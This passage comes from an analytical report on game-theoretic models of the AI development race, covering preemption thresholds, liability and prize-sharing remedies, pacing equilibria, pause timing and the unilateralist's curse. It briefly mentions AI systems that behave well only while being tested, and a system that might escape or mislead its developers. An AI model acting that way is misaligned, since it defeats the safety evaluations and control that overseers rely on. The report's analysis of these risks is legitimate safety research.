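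Rivals may behave similarly even when they can buy safety, which Tan's countries cannot. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, these firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

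### What happens if nobody deploys

Tan's result seems to contradict the models in which enough danger turns the race into an assurance game. To compare them, we can add the outcome where both countries wait, which is worth 0 to each on Tan's scale. Our extended game uses I = 1, S = 0, D = 10, p = 0.5 and a prize of 6, which is inside the suicide region. If both countries deploy, each is equally likely to be first, and only the first incurs the cost.

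| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| **A deploys** | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

As Tan finds, if B deploys, A does better to deploy too, because −4 is better than −5. But if B waits, A does better to wait, because 0 is better than −3. The countries are therefore in an assurance game, where both waiting and both deploying are equilibria.

The same is true of every prize in the region. Below the survival threshold, deploying alone is worse than nobody deploying. Above the preemption threshold, deploying is better than following. With these numbers, the prize determines the game:

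| Prize, V | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Waiting is best whatever the rival does |
| 2 to 12 (the suicide region) | Assurance game |
| 12 to 22 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 22 | Deadlock: both prefer a race to mutual restraint |

The loss from disaster, D, cancels out of A's decision only when A assumes that B will deploy. If B might wait, a larger D gives A a much stronger reason to wait too. With a prize of 6 and D = 10, A should wait if it is more than 25% confident that B will. If D is 100, that threshold falls to 2%. A larger prize raises the threshold. With D = 10, it is 5% for a prize of 3 and 82% for a prize of 11.

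Abraham and colleagues found an assurance game in their model for RAND, a result that Tan disputes. They assume that if either country accelerates, both bear a cost, c. If the rival is already accelerating, c does not affect a country's choice, because both countries bear it anyway. If the rival is not accelerating, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. A and B are the payoffs for arriving first and second, and x is the chance that a slower country still beats an accelerating rival. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so any c above 2 makes mutual restraint stable.

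Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on what waiting achieves. A nuclear power that holds back while deterrence works keeps the peace, so Tan gives waiting a payoff of 0. This makes the threshold for a first strike (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which is the survival threshold with S = 0. A more destructive war makes a strike less attractive, but more destructive AI does not make deployment less attractive, because Tan assumes that a country that holds back on AI will become a follower. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead treats the AI race as closely analogous to the decision to use nuclear weapons, because mutual restraint preserves the status quo in both.

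Katzke and Futerman share some of Tan's assumptions, including that the first country to succeed gains a decisive advantage, but they conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. They can agree with Tan about how bad it is to lose and still disagree about whether a country that waits is sure to lose.

### When waiting means losing

Tan's comparison is right if the rival will deploy soon whatever the other country does. This might be because the rival is so committed that no offer could change its mind, or because it can't tell whether an offer is sincere. *Nuclear fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute in January 2026, describes the alternative to racing as "guaranteed defeat". If defeat is guaranteed, the top row of the game above has only one possible outcome, and A should deploy.

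Countries are more likely to deploy despite expecting disaster when they have more competitors. Tan notes that with more than two countries, the loss from disaster still cancels between any two of them. But a country that wants to wait must also be confident that every rival will wait. If each rival has an 80% chance of waiting, independently of the others, the chance that none deploys is 80% with one rival and 33% with five.

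The comparison with nobody deploying is right if restraint by one country makes restraint by the other more likely, and each can check on the other before it is too late. It is also right if the rival is years from being able to deploy. Tan agrees that if reliable monitoring shows the rival is far behind, the leader can ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. Tan expects this to change when the rival gets close, because a country that sees its opponent about to win may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense.

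Tan places the United States and China in the suicide region because they are racing despite the danger. But they could also be racing because they do not trust each other, or because their leaders think success is likely. At p = 0.95, with the same costs as before, the survival threshold is only about 1.6, so a country with a prize of 2 should deploy even without a rival. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the leaders believe about the danger and about each other.

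Tan also argues that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection does not apply in an assurance game, where each side prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same.

### What a social planner would do

To measure how much harm the race does, Tan asks when a benevolent planner would deploy if it cared equally about both countries. The planner adds the leader's and follower's payoffs:

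pV − 2(1 − p)D − I.

This is positive when the prize is above (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p. With I = 1, D = 10 and p = 0.5, the planner's threshold is 22, which is also where the prisoner's dilemma ended in the table above. The threshold rises to 190 at p = 0.1 and 2,080 at p = 0.01.

A country can deploy too early even if it ignores its rival and deploys only when it expects to gain. With a prize of 15 and p = 0.5, the leader expects to gain 1.5 but the follower expects to lose 5, so together they expect to lose 3.5.

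The planner's threshold is still low for two reasons. First, it ignores everyone outside the race. If eight more countries would each lose 10 in a disaster and gain nothing from success, the threshold at p = 0.5 would rise from 22 to 102. Second, it only marks where deployment breaks even, which may be long before the best time to deploy. With a prize of 24 and p = 0.5, deploying is worth 1 to the two countries together. If more research raised p to 0.9 and the prize stayed the same, deploying would be worth 18.6.

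### Making the leader liable

Since the cost of disaster cancels because both countries bear it, Tan proposes an extra cost that falls only on the leader. If the leader also has to pay a private liability, P, when its system fails, the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − p)P)/((1 − 2S)p).

In a winner-takes-all race, the preemption threshold equals the planner's threshold when the leader's liability, P, is 2D. Tan calls this the double liability rule. With D = 10, the leader would owe 20, and the preemption threshold at p = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 22. The December 2025 version gave a different formula, which implied that a winner-takes-all race needs no liability, even though the leader would still have a reason to deploy too early.

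The liability is twice D because Tan assumes that the rival is about to deploy. A leader that causes a disaster loses 30, its own loss of 10 plus the liability of 20, but it would also have lost 10 by following. The difference is 20, which equals the total harm to both countries. If waiting would instead preserve the status quo, the leader already counts its own loss of 10, so a liability of D, or 10, for the harm to its rival produces the same threshold of 22. The liability of D in this second case is this report's own calculation.

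Nobody could collect the money after a disaster that killed everyone, so Tan proposes collecting it in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond (a security whose holders lose their money if a specified event occurs). The leader would forfeit this money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

This answers the objection about timing but does not quite match Tan's formula, which multiplies the liability by 1 − p, the chance of disaster. A developer without a certificate loses its deposit for certain, so the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − p)D, or 10 instead of 20 when p = 0.5. It approaches the full 2D as p approaches zero.

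The certificate must also be a reliable sign that the system is safe. If no method can make the system safe, an honest inspector will never approve it, and a leader that deploys it anyway loses the deposit. Tan concedes that a leader might willingly pay that price for total dominance. If inspectors approve the system by mistake, the leader gets its money back and the liability does not deter it.

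No one could post a deposit as large as the cost of global ruin. Tan acknowledges this and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still help in the model, where P = 5 raises the preemption threshold at p = 0.5 from 2 to 7. Tan adds that developers cannot tell whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or a fatal one, so a penalty for unsafe deployment should discourage both.

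*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers damages of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. It calls existential risks commercially uninsurable, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce existential risk where the two are correlated. That correlation is plausible if the same kind of failure causes both. The precautions would not help much if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a fatal disaster.

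The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in Noema that ordinary liability stops working for the largest harms, because a company pays nothing more for harm beyond what its assets and insurance can cover. He proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that companies pay for the larger risk before a disaster that courts might not survive. These damages would fall on one developer and not its rival, so they would not cancel out in Tan's model. But Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI that the approach works less well for dangers that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first.

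The countries in Tan's model also have no higher authority that could force them to comply with an agreement. Kapelko objects that all Tan's remedies require one, and instead proposes a broker that AI developers would use voluntarily. The broker would help them share computing power and data, charge them for the added danger, and spend the money on safety research. Kapelko proves that this would eventually close the suicide region if S is above zero and the research does not mainly speed up AI.

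The proof assumes that safety research can bring p as close to 1 as necessary. With I = 1, S = 0.1 and D = 10, the region closes only when p reaches 0.9875. If research could never raise p that high, the broker would keep making AI more valuable to deploy without closing the region.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other main remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. The preemption threshold matches the planner's when

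I/((1 − 2S)p) = (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p.

Solving for S gives

S = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D).

With I = 1 and D = 10, the follower must receive 45% of the prize at p = 0.5 and 48% at p = 0.01. As the disaster gets worse, the required share approaches one half. With an equal split, leading has no advantage, because both countries gain equally from success and only the leader pays the cost of deployment.

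In Tan's model, sharing the winnings removes the reason to deploy first, and it would do so even if precautions never worked. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, sharing helps by encouraging teams to take more precautions.

A country would still have to believe that the winner would share. Tan describes the arrangement as a treaty that redistributes the gains after deployment, but assumes that the winner will dominate its rival in every domain. A country with that much power could break the treaty. Sharing is easier to enforce when the leader's advantage is limited, but the race is also less extreme in that case. The countries could reduce this problem by giving each other a stake in the system, or some control over it, before anyone deploys.

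Tan would rather set the follower's share too high than too low, because nobody knows the values of p and D, and a delayed benefit is easier to recover from than extinction. But a share of one half or more removes any incentive to lead, even when p is close to 1, so countries would need another way to decide when to deploy a system that had become safe.

### Whether smaller disasters would stop the race

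Tan argues that a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race, although many people expect such a "warning shot" to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that crashes world markets and a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Tan's reason is that these events would mainly convince countries that D is larger, and D does not affect the preemption threshold. A higher D even gives a country a reason to hurry if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's.

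Countries could also learn from a disaster that their precautions work less well than they thought. If this lowered p from 0.5 to 0.1, the preemption threshold in the earlier example would rise from 2 to 10, and two countries competing for a prize of 6 would both stop. A warning shot can therefore halt the race even in Tan's model, if it changes beliefs about the chance of success.

It can also help if each country thinks the other might wait. In the game with a prize of 6, raising D from 10 to 100 cut the confidence a country needed that the other would wait from 25% to 2%. For this to work, each country must know that the other has also become more worried, which is more likely after a public accident than a secret one.

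Public reaction could also change the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents might cause a backlash that stalls development and reduces the advantage of being first. Tan similarly accepts that a warning shot would help if it were severe enough to make governments adopt liability rules or share the prize.

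## Working out when delay reduces the risk

In Tan's model, delay eventually reduces the risk because AI becomes safer with each year of research. But more time might improve safety as little as more money does.

Suppose a system built today would have a 5% chance of success. If each year of research adds 10 percentage points, a developer that waits five years has a 55% chance. If research adds nothing, the chance after five years is still 5%, and a developer that waits for better odds will never build. The delay still gives everyone five more years of the present world, which is worth something, but whoever builds after it is as likely to cause a disaster as before.

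### A race with a moving safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. In their model, safety advances at its own speed. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so two years of racing add 2. The capability frontier is the capability of the firm that is ahead.

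The safety threshold is the highest level of capability the world can handle safely. It rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1, and neither firm can make it rise faster. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can occur at a hazard rate λ. If λ is a constant 0.7 per year, a year above the threshold means about a 50% chance of disaster. The hazard can also rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

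A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that races for a year multiplies its profit by 7.4 if its rival stands still and by 2.7 if its rival also races. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and this is the only harm they take into account.

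### When the firms slow down

Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. They can pace, which means developing at the same speed as the threshold rises. Their profits then grow at a rate of g(α − β), with no risk. If they both race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, the value of each option, per unit of current profit, is:

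- **Both pace forever:** 1/(r − g(α − β))
- **Both race forever:** 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing, and λ is the danger they avoid. When λ is below the right-hand side, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm can race alone and do at least as well as if both raced. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing is an equilibrium when λ is equal to or above the right-hand side.

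Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. Imagine a firm that is slightly ahead, with its capability exactly at the threshold, and a rival that always races. By pacing, the leader avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, but its own profit grows more slowly, by (1 − g)α. The rival advances at full speed either way, so β drops out of the comparison. Racing is therefore an equilibrium as long as

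λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is 0.1 ahead and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down but the rival keeps racing after catching up, it gets 0.340. If the rival also slows down once they are level, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. So the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to slow down too.

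The threat of a race can support this kind of restraint. Each firm can pace for as long as the other does, and race forever if the other ever departs from the agreed path. Fudenberg and Koh show that, where racing is a credible punishment, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to a race at every point along the way.

### When safety advances more slowly

The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.7. The last column uses the discount rate from the paper's examples, r = 3. The rate has to be high because profits grow so quickly. Racing is worth 0.370 in every row.

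| Speed of safety, g | Pacing is an equilibrium at or above | Racing is an equilibrium at or below | Equilibrium at λ = 0.7 | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Only racing | 0.345 |

In this model, firms are less careful when safety research is slow. A firm that paces gives up a tenth of its possible progress when g is 0.9 and nine-tenths when g is 0.1, but the hazard it avoids is 0.7 in both cases. As g falls towards 0, the cutoffs approach 1 and 2.

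Even with g at 0.5, these firms pace only if racing carries at least a 39% chance of disaster in the first year. The threshold is this high because profits grow rapidly. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the same firms would pace at an annual risk of 5%. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would also be more willing to pace if they took the rest of society's losses into account.

If the hazard rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold, faster safety progress makes racing safer, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but it also reduces what a firm gains by racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that the smaller gain matters at least as much as the added safety when the hazard levels off or rises in a straight line, so faster safety progress still favors pacing. Patience also favors pacing, because the worst dangers of a race come later. But when the hazard rises in a straight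 line, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because the frontier moves above the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

### When safety does not advance at all

The model requires g to be above 0. This report extends the model by setting g = 0 in its formulas, which represents a world where neither money nor time makes AI safer. The threshold then never moves, so firms that pause at it must pause forever. They keep the AI they already have but can never safely build anything more capable.

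With α = 2 and β = 1, stopping forever is an equilibrium only if the hazard λ is at least 1, which means at least a 63% chance of disaster within a year. At λ = 0.7, the firms race even though their chance of lasting ten years is less than one in a thousand. They prefer this to stopping forever because they expect rapid profits before the disaster. A government that put a high value on the world as it is would stop them.

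The effect of a pause also depends heavily on whether it starts before or after the frontier crosses the threshold. If the frontier is already 0.2 above the threshold when both firms pause, the danger continues until safety catches up. The table shows how long that takes and the chance of disaster in the meantime, calculated here with λ = 0.7.

| Speed of safety, g | Length of pause needed | Chance of disaster during the pause |
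|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 years | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 years | 24% |
| 0.1 | 2 years | 75% |
| 0 | Forever | 100% |

The firms would not choose to pause in any of these cases. With r = 3, they would wait for safety to catch up only if they had overshot the threshold by less than 0.18 at g = 0.9, or less than 0.04 at g = 0.5. If an outside authority forced them to pause at g = 0.5, a 24% risk of disaster would remain, whereas a race that never stopped would eventually end in disaster.

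When g is 0 and the hazard is constant, firms above the threshold race however high the hazard is. Pausing leaves them in the same danger with no growth, so it is always worse for them than racing. If the hazard rose with capability, a pause would at least keep the hazard from rising further.

Firms in the model cannot switch off their most dangerous systems, because development speeds cannot go below 0 and so capability never falls. Suppose that two tied firms, 0.1 above a fixed threshold, could return to it together. They would give up about 10% of their profits and escape the danger. With the same parameters as before, they would prefer this to racing if λ were above about 1.3, which corresponds to a 73% chance of disaster within a year. In practice, a company could withdraw an AI system that runs only on its own computers, but not one that others have already downloaded or stolen.

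### Hidden progress

So far, each firm could always see its rival's capability. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A model produces profit and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only when it is deployed.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can therefore race for a period L before its rival finds out. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even if nobody is watching. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if L is short enough.

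The next table gives the longest delay that still allows pacing, calculated from the paper's formula with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard, λ | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 32 days |
| 0.7 | 72 days |
| 0.8 | 127 days |
| 0.9 | 222 days |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator inside the firm. This would shorten the delay, but it would not help if the hazard were below the lower cutoff.

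The firms must also know where the threshold is. If both overestimate it, they can keep to an agreed pace and still face the full hazard. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025) treats this knowledge as a separate ability. He uses "safety range" to mean the capabilities that developers can handle safely. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and capability restraint keeps development inside it. If safety progress is impossible, developers can rely only on risk evaluation and restraint, and both have to work for as long as anyone can build systems beyond the range.

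A threshold might also reduce the danger without removing it, which would give firms less reason to wait. Suppose, as a further extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that pacing carries its own hazard, h. The firms then compare λ − h with the two cutoffs. With λ = 0.7, h = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the difference is 0.4, so they race.

### Waiting for knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two countries that learn while they wait. Each country is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. In every round, it can deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A country at the top level can deploy with no risk.

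Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. If both countries wait for the top level from equal positions, each has an even chance of winning and so expects to lose e/2. A country that deploys a weaker version now has some chance, w, of ending the race immediately, which includes a smaller chance, d, of causing a disaster. Under the paper's conditions, both countries wait until deployment is safe if

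e × w ≤ 2d.

For example, if w is 12% and d is 1%, the countries wait only if enmity is below about 0.17. So even countries that know a completely safe version is coming may deploy early, unless they care little about who wins.

Partial progress on safety can increase the risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both countries wait while one is behind, and they deploy a weaker version if they draw level. If researchers reduce that chance to below 17%, both countries deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. The overall risk is lowest when the most powerful version is either very safe or very dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back safety findings until the technology is much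 safer. At high enmity, however, sharing the findings reduces the risk because countries would deploy the technology anyway.

In another variant, where no level of knowledge is completely safe, the main results were similar, although the countries had less reason to wait. Waiting still helped because more knowledge let a country deploy any given version of the AI more safely. If knowledge had no effect on the danger, waiting to learn would be pointless.

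### Whether safety research needs frontier systems

All these models assume that safety research continues during a delay. That may be false if researchers need more capable systems to study and to help them. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person and then use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this need for more capable systems as part of the case for racing, but they argue that racing would make safety research less likely to succeed.

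We can extend Fudenberg and Koh's model to include the dispute. Suppose safety advances by 0.25 a year on its own, and by another 0.5 for every unit the frontier advances.

| Speed of development | Speed of safety | Change in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Safety research is three times as fast during a race as during a pause. Even so, if the frontier is already above the threshold, a complete pause closes the gap fastest, because each unit of new capability brings only half a unit of safety. Racing would close the gap faster only if each unit of capability brought more than one unit of safety. So people who make this objection need to show that frontier systems help safety research more than they add to the danger.

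The objection is stronger if safety never advances on its own. Without the 0.25 in this example, a pause would leave the gap unchanged. Racing would still widen the gap, so the firms would have no safe way forward and would have to stay at the threshold or go back to it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses the same idea to argue for pausing late. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, expects a burst of safety progress once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent. For weeks or months, they could study the real system, test how it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Progress would stay fast for about a year, slow down over several years and eventually become very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

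This plan depends on the burst of progress. If it never comes, the developers will have hurried to build a dangerous system and gained nothing for safety. They would also have to study the system without letting it escape or mislead them. Bostrom's calculations are for a single decision-maker, whereas a developer in a race would have to pause just when a rival might be about to finish.

### Whether progress resumes in a jump

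A pause on building advanced AI may not stop progress in computer chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could use several years of these improvements at once. Bostrom warns that this build-up, often called an overhang, could make progress explosive and more dangerous than if AI had advanced steadily. People would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause could last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

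In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a pause reduces the risk depends on whether safety advances faster than the build-up of better chips and algorithms. Suppose, as another extension, that capability is at the threshold when a two-year pause begins, and that safety progress raises the threshold by 0.5 a year. The threshold is then 1 unit higher when the pause ends. If the better chips and algorithms let capability jump by 0.6, it will still be 0.4 below the threshold. If they let it jump by 1.2, developers can overshoot the threshold by 0.2 as soon as the pause ends. If safety does not advance, any jump takes capability above the threshold.

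Developers could leave the pause gradually and then pace, instead of using all their new chips and algorithms immediately. But the build-up makes an agreement to do so more fragile, because a developer that cheats can gain a large lead almost at once. In the earlier example with g at 0.5, a firm that raced secretly for 72 days gained a lead of only about 0.1. After the two-year pause, it could make most of the 1.2 jump before anyone noticed.

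A broader pause could reduce the build-up. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban that would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. But Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause may require a powerful system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and aging that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it succeeds, because they would then always face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if the risk of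 killing everyone were below 97%.

On the payoff scale used in earlier sections, these figures set the status quo value, a, at 40/1,400, or about 0.03. At that value, even a very small chance of success justifies building. The result depends heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 72%.

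Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. Waiting makes the eventual launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The following table, calculated for this report from his life expectancies, illustrates the trade-off. It uses no discounting and assumes that the risk falls at a constant percentage rate.

| Rate at which the risk falls | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if the risk is 50% today | Delay if the risk is 99% today |
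|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | None | Never launch |
| 1% a year | 69% | None | 36 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 100% a year | 2% | 3 years | 4 years |

Delays are short when safety improves very quickly, because a few years are enough. They can also be short when safety improves slowly, because people gain little by waiting. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and most of the delays in his results are shorter than ten years.

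When time has no effect on safety, a delay of a few years is never the best choice. The people considered here should launch at once if the risk is below 97% and never launch if it is higher. Bostrom likewise finds that when the risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who thinks that neither money nor time can make AI safe can accept Bostrom's framework and still conclude that nobody should build it.

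He also lists ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful countries or into the military. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which would be a serious loss if safety improved during the pause but the right result if safety could never improve.

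Other people object to the framework itself. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote it in support of acceleration even though it makes no policy recommendations. Someone who replied conceded that considering only existing people may not be the correct view, but defended studying it as part of a more complex one.

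In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also says that he had planned to analyze how timing affects the risk of extinction, but set that question aside. Considering it could completely change the answer about timing, because extinction would prevent the lives of all future generations, while a delay would only postpone them. As Bostrom notes, he argued in 2003 that when future generations are counted, even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

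### Finding out whether time is helping

Nobody knows in advance whether or how fast safety will improve, so Bostrom also considers a developer that tests its system during a pause and uses the results to decide when to launch. In his model, a system with a 10% risk of disaster passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 90% risk passes 10% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

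Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling fairly safe ones apart. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% risk. One pass makes the lower figure nine times as likely as the higher one. But if the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, even five passes in a row make the lower figure only 1.8 times as likely. A developer could run these tests for a long time without learning whether another year of waiting had halved the risk.

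The tests also have to measure the real risk. If a system behaves well only while people are testing it, its test results may improve every year while the risk stays the same, and the developer may launch the system when the developer should have abstained.

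## Allowing developers to disagree about the danger

The build-or-abstain game assumed that both developers know the chance of success, p. Real developers have to act on estimates, and if nothing can make a system safe, any estimate above zero is a mistake. With a status quo value of 0.5, a developer that estimates p at 0.6 will build even if its rival abstains, whether p is actually 0.6 or 0. AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ so widely that mistakes of this size are likely.

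### Believing that a rival is more dangerous

In Tan's basic model, both countries have the same chance of success, and the harm from a disaster cancels out of the decision to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also considers a country that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Let p₁ be the chance it gives its own system and p₂ the chance it gives its rival's. If the winner takes the whole prize, the country's expected payoffs are:

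- **If it deploys first:** p₁V − (1 − p₁)D − I
- **If its rival deploys first:** −(1 − p₂)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives its advantage from deploying:

p₁V − I + D(p₁ − p₂).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. The loss from disaster, D, no longer cancels out, and a larger D now makes the country more eager to deploy.

Suppose I = 1, D = 100, p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0. The premium is 5, which is more than the cost of deploying, so deploying is better than following whatever the size of the prize. With a prize of 0, the country would expect −96 from deploying and −100 from letting its rival go first. If both chances are 0, the premium is also 0, and deploying is worse than following by 1, however large the prize.

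An advantage of one percentage point is enough to cover the cost of deploying when D is 100, and a hundredth of a point is enough when D is 10,000. The developers who fear a disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they think they are slightly more careful than their rivals.

Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. In Tan's account, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Two developers can each believe that they are the safer one, but at most one can be right, and neither is right if no developer can achieve safety.

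Tan suggests that such differences could arise because some developers invest more in safety research. The extra investment would justify the premium only if the research worked. If spending cannot raise p, a larger safety budget is not evidence that a developer's system is safer.

The premium also applies only if the rival would otherwise deploy. With the same numbers and a prize of 100, the country expects −91 from deploying alone and 0 if nobody deploys. If the rival tries to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, trying too improves the country's expected payoff by only 4.5. It should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will also wait is more than about 5%. This last calculation uses Tan's payoffs but is not in the paper. The result fits the behavior of Amodei and Musk, who both supported slower development in September 2026, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

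### How one optimist can decide for everyone

Developers can also build too readily when they are not rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members care only about the common good. Any member can carry out a project without the others' consent, and each judges its value separately, with some error. The project goes ahead if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. A harmful project is therefore more likely to go ahead in a larger group, a problem Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

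If each of N actors has a probability u of wrongly judging the project safe enough, the probability that someone builds is

1 − (1 − u)ᴺ.

With u at 5%, this is 5% for one actor, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

Wild rabbits reached Australia in this way. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, introduced a few, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

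Tan presents the saviour premium as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two have different causes. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out, whereas the premium exists only because a developer thinks it does. The curse can also arise without enmity between developers, so making them friendlier would not remove it.

Both problems can occur together. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, but at first told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

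More actors do not always mean more risk. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that the chance of a mistake approaches 100% as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be and the project's harm exceeds that limit. In Grace's example of eating sand, the danger is plain enough to stop everyone.

### When developers make the same mistake

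The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they may often be wrong together. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flawed test misleads everyone, and that otherwise each developer has about a 1% chance of making its own mistake. Each still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that somebody builds grows more slowly as the number of developers rises.

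| Number of developers | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |

Shared errors make a reckless builder less likely, but they also make mistakes harder to catch. If five developers with independent errors decide by majority vote, they wrongly approve the project only about 0.1% of the time. If their errors are mostly shared, they wrongly approve it 4% of the time, because the same flawed test misleads most of them.

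### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should act alone less often, until the group as a whole no longer acts too readily. They suggest three ways to do this.

The members can share their evidence and reasoning. This may still leave them in disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share.

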